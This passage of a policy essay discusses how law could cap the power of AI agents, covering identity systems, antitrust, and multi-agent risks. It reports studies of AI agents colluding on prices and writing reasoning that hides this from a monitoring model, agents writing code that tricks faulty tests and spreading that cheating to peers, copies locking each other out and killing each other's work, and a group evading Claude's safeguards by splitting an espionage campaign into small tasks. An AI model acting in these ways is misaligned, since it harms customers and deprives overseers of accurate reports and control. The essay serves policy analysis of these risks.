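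An owner could also replace the model that had run an A-corp for ten clean years and keep the high limit that record had earned. But if every new model reset the record, few A-corps would ever get far above the starting limit, because developers release new models every few months.

### Agents that never register

Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a seller of illegal goods may prefer not to know who is buying. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to show A-corp credentials in significant transactions and businesses to check them. A business that did not check might share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents might lose access to banks and payment systems. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

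These rules would work well against an agent that rents computing power from a large cloud company, but less well against one that runs on its owner's machines or on hijacked computers. An agent could also pretend to be a person, or hire one to sign for it, because people acting for themselves would face no new checks. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), current identity systems cannot verifiably tell AI agents from humans. This allows sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many.

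### Work on agent identifiers

Governments have begun to build identity systems for AI agents. Estonia plans to give AI assistants their own ID numbers (Stan, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, 2026). An assistant there now has to log in as its user, which gives it access to everything the user can reach. Prime Minister Kristen Michal wants to give agents limited powers that people can audit. In June 2026, China released a national standard that covers identity codes for agents (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026).

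The United States is at an earlier stage. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing agents' identity. In February the federal standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

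Most of these projects deal with thin identity. They can help a bank find out who sent an agent, but not how many agents it is dealing with. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a scheme in which the person or company controlling an agent registers an identifier for it, and a trusted issuer then checks which language model it runs. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft system that ties an agent to an internet domain name, but Magpie could buy fifty domain names for a few hundred dollars.

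Some agent identity designs would make a cap harder to enforce. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities that depend on an agent's current code and model. This would help expose tampering, but an identity that expires after a task is a poor basis for adding up what the agent has accumulated. The IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, lets many instances share one agent identity, as long as each can be traced to a human. It also avoids universal identifiers and tracking across services.

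That protects users from surveillance, but a regulator enforcing a cap would need to know that an agent with $1 million at one bank also has $1 million at another. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for.

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that ran into problems when an agent's language model alone controlled the security procedures. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that none of several new methods can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the result of manipulation. Identifiers could therefore be used to count agents by owner or by credentials, but not yet by goal.

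### What to cap, and who could enforce it

| What the law caps | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money held | Banks and payment companies | An agent can spend money as fast as it comes in |
| Computing power in use | Cloud companies and other data centre owners | Privately owned or hijacked chips |
| Permissions, such as the largest payment allowed | Businesses that check tokens | Many agents can each use the same permission |
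| Number of copies | Developers and cloud companies | Nobody can count all the copies of a model that anyone can download |

A cap on how much money an agent holds does little to limit how much it spends. An agent that never holds more than $1 million can still spend $365 million a year if it earns and spends $1 million every day. A cap on the number of copies has a similar flaw, because one copy on fast chips can do the work of many on slow ones.

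With a cap on computing power, a regulator wouldn't have to count copies. If Magpie may use 100 chips, it can run one copy on all of them or fifty copies on two chips each, and the total is the same. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator would have few firms to supervise, though some of them would be enforcing the limit on their own competitors. The limit would need regular revision. If better software halved the computing needed for a task every eight months, the same 100 chips could do eight times as much work after two years.

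Current laws on AI computing power impose duties on developers above a threshold but don't cap how much they can use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and requires large developers of such models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes human control. A developer that meets these duties can train a model with a hundred times as many calculations. By contrast, the US cap on bank deposits blocks most acquisitions that would give a bank more than 10% of the country's deposits.

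Both AI thresholds measure the computing used to train a model. Once a model has crossed one, its developer can run any number of copies without crossing another. Arbel and colleagues add that SB 53 doesn't specify how to attribute an escape from human control when a model runs as millions of instances.

The most workable cap would probably apply to the total money or computing power held under all credentials with the same owner or under the same control. It would count Magpie's fifty copies as one agent even if they ran fifty A-corps, unless their owner used other people to conceal the ownership. But it would count fifty agents with fifty real owners separately, even if the agents found it useful to act together.

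## Would divided AI agents stay divided, and would division make them safer?

Fifty trading agents with fifty different owners could still act as one. They could message one another and agree on a plan. They could watch one another's prices and learn that they all earn more by not competing, which economists call tacit collusion. Or, if they all run on the same model, they could make the same choice without knowing that the others exist.

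Antitrust law can punish the owners of AI agents for an agreement, but it mostly permits tacit collusion and has no rule for agents that merely behave alike.

### Collusion with and without words

AI agents make agreements when they can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and competed to sell it, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

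A court could treat the private messages as evidence of an agreement, as it would emails between executives. Price matching is usually legal, as when a petrol station copies the price across the street. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) explains that the law tolerates this largely because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking.

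When sellers all charge a high price, each is tempted to undercut the rest. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses an experimental market in which four sellers offer a product that costs 1.00 to make. If they compete, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others then cut their prices too and everyone goes back to earning 0.08, that seller loses 0.12 in every later round, and after two such rounds it is worse off than if it had never cut its price. A patient seller therefore has a reason to keep its price high even if nobody has asked it to.

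*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) showed that agents built on GPT-4 reach high prices in this kind of market. The agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

### Telling agents not to collude

*Collusion Risks* repeated the test with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two sellers set prices for 300 rounds in each of 20 runs. They started near the competitive price of $1.47 but charged $1.67 on average, and captured about 44% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought them.

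When the researchers also told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. The agents' profits fell, so they were probably pricing badly rather than colluding better, but their customers still paid more. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, responded better to such instructions.

The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behaviour. The researchers could push the agents from almost perfect competition to heavy collusion by altering the model's internal activity while it reasoned. Another AI model read the reasoning and put the probability of collusion at about a third in every case. A plaintiff who obtained the instructions and the reasoning might therefore find nothing incriminating in either.

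*Collusion Risks* proposes requiring such agents to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. One objection is that this holds software to a stricter standard than human executives, who are free to watch and respond to their rivals. The paper replies that the law is lenient with executives because tacit collusion is hard for them, and that it is easy for AI agents. This is a good reply if tacit collusion is as easy for agents in real markets as it is in the laboratory.

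### What laboratory markets leave out

Collusion often broke down when experimenters made the sellers less alike or added more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the prices set by agents built on DeepSeek-R1 with the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
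| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A large model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee found that markets mixing models from different companies were, on average, about as collusive as markets where every seller used the same model. The tests used cheap models from four companies, in every combination of four of a kind, two and two, and one of each. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the available monopoly profit, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise prices first but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced just below it. A law that punished whichever firm raised its price first would miss the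 firms that gained most.

Differences in setup could explain why these two studies seem to conflict. Keppo and colleagues disrupted collusion by giving agents different aims or information, while Lee's agents all had the same aim and saw the same price history. A rule requiring sellers to buy their agents from different AI companies might therefore achieve little if every seller still told its agent to maximize long-run profit.

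How a company sets up its pricing agent also affects competition. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price each round after seeing their rivals' past prices. Agents moved towards competition when they saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally changed strategy.

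These experiments cannot show how common collusion will be outside the laboratory, because their markets have only a handful of sellers, customers whose preferences never change and no newcomers. *Collusion Risks* points out that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. The best field evidence is about older pricing software. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that in areas with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing algorithms but not when only one did.

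The experiments suggest that regulators can reduce tacit collusion. Merger control can keep the number of sellers up, and a ban on sharing price data can make it harder for sellers to notice and punish price cuts. Penalties may work better than warnings. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that an external enforcement system reduced collusion among AI-run firms, while a prompt forbidding it did not.

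### When copies make the same choice

Hiding prices would do nothing about agents that choose alike because they share a model. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million.

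Separate AI agents may still be dangerous if they all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 trading agents has a 1% chance on any day of selling everything in a panic. If their mistakes are independent, an average of one agent panics each day, which barely moves the market. If all 100 are copies that react identically to the same news, the average is still one panic a day, but no agent sells on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day they all sell at once and the market crashes.

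Antitrust law has no close equivalent for this. The copies have made no agreement and acquired nothing, and each may be far too small to monopolize a market. The nearest comparison is common ownership, where investors who hold shares in competing firms might weaken competition without any agreement, but in that case a regulator can at least look up who holds the shares.

Courts hear cases about rival firms that use the same pricing software. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, targeted the sharing of information between landlords. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has urged the agencies to require evidence of coordination, not just "parallel use" of a tool. That requirement is sensible for price-fixing, since a firm should not become a conspirator by buying a popular product. But it also means that antitrust law would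 not reach copies of an AI agent that panic-sell at the same time without coordinating.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that behave well alone can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. An agent could submit honest work, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that tricked the test.

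When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left the code visible, 34% of the agents that saw the code still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

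These figures come mostly from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A population of different models might therefore contain cheating that would spread widely through a population of copies. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so relying on any one company's models would be risky. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

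### Can agents police one another?

Arbel and colleagues think that having many agents would make the world safer. If AI systems hold property through many A-corps, most of those systems will profit from trade and predictable courts, so they would have a reason to help stop a rogue system that threatened trade or the courts. A system that could get rich lawfully would also have less to gain from going rogue.

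Some evidence suggests that agents will police one another without being told to. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on the same Gemini model worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints. In a smaller case from Bau Lab (2026), an agent noticed someone trying to manipulate it and warned another agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

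The DeepMind case shows that copies of one model can take opposite sides, but the whistleblowers in that case were too slow. In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent had posted a warning, and to two when there were two warnings. In another experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

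Guards that share a model may share its blind spots. Suppose each of three guards misses a certain kind of fraud 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that miss the same cases, all three miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third guards add nothing. As a partial remedy, Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could require developers to train models in different ways.

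The agents also have weaker incentives to stop a rogue than the argument implies. If a rogue would cost each of 1,000 A-corps $100,000, and stopping it would cost $10 million, together they would come out $90 million ahead by stopping it. But no single A-corp would pay $10 million to save $100,000, so they would have to organize and share the cost. If they can organize against a rogue, they could also organize against a tax or a regulator.

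Divided agents may fight, too. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software and told each, without mentioning the others, to rewrite it in a different programming language. The copies locked one another out of their accounts and wrote programs to kill each other's work. With Mythos 5, a recent model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

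*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among four kinds of actor in society: people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. The proposal is modelled on constitutions that separate powers. An advantage of this broader balance is that it doesn't rely on AI systems to restrain each other. But an AI system needs some independence to act as a check, and today a handful of companies train the leading models and can change or withdraw them. Until that changes, a model seems more like an extension of its developer's power than a separate actor that could oppose the developer.

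### Racing, waivers and a lawsuit

Dividing AI developers creates a different danger. Suppose two developers could each spend three more months testing a model. If both wait, neither loses customers, but if only one waits, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other. Each has a reason to release early, even if each would prefer that both wait. Felstead argues that this pressure could lead developers to neglect safety, and that working together would relieve the pressure. They could, for example, test one another's models or share reports of accidents.

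AI companies could also agree to slow down, but this carries a much higher legal risk because it restricts output. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of what they pay for. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But they also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down.

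Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. They may struggle to prove an agreement, since praising an idea on social media is not the same as promising to delay a product. The suit could deter cooperation even if it fails. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's earlier statement that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, so other companies may decide it is safer not to ask for one.

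The administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A later Law360 headline sums up the official view: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which proposes another structure for safety talks, calls the request a ruse. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

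The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also spare the leading companies the cost of competing. There is much less reason for suspicion when companies share the results of safety tests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already covers such cooperation or the agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

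Such guidance is missing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) criticises the agencies for withdrawing their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. An article in Lawfare suggests either new guidance that would put good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or a law modelled on the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. ICLE wants to restore the old safe harbour for competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%, but the leading AI developers' combined share would probably exceed that.

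The government could also require every developer to run the same tests before release, so companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation. President Trump has rejected such calls, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and an American rule would leave Chinese developers free to keep racing. Still, racing is a weak argument for letting one developer dominate, because common safety rules would reduce the pressure to race without concentrating power.

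### Losing influence without a dominant agent

Even if no agent exceeded its cap, people could still be left with little power. If the cap allowed each agent to hold $1 million, ten million agents could together own $10 trillion. Similarly, every market looks competitive in an economy where the same hundred firms sell everything.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and officials and artists lose their roles in the same way. Companies that profit from the change use their money to influence laws and culture in its favour. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to listen to them. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this.

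Safety can also be lost piecemeal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group got past Claude's safeguards in 2025 by splitting an espionage campaign into tasks so that no single agent had to do anything that looked alarming.

Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors. These policies are sound while voters have power, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that this power will fade. A tax or a ban is therefore much more likely to succeed if Congress acts early, while the government still depends on people's work.

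Other critics doubt that the decline would go so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms behind two of these scenarios, including one in which AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. People who lose their jobs or their say usually object, and they can strike or vote while doing so still has some effect. But resistance is harder to organize against many small changes than against one company or machine, and each employer that refuses to automate may lose business to one that automates.

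To answer this objection, a limit would have to apply to AI agents as a group. Lawmakers could reserve certain decisions, such as those of judges and military commanders, for people, no matter how many agents were available or how little each one owned.
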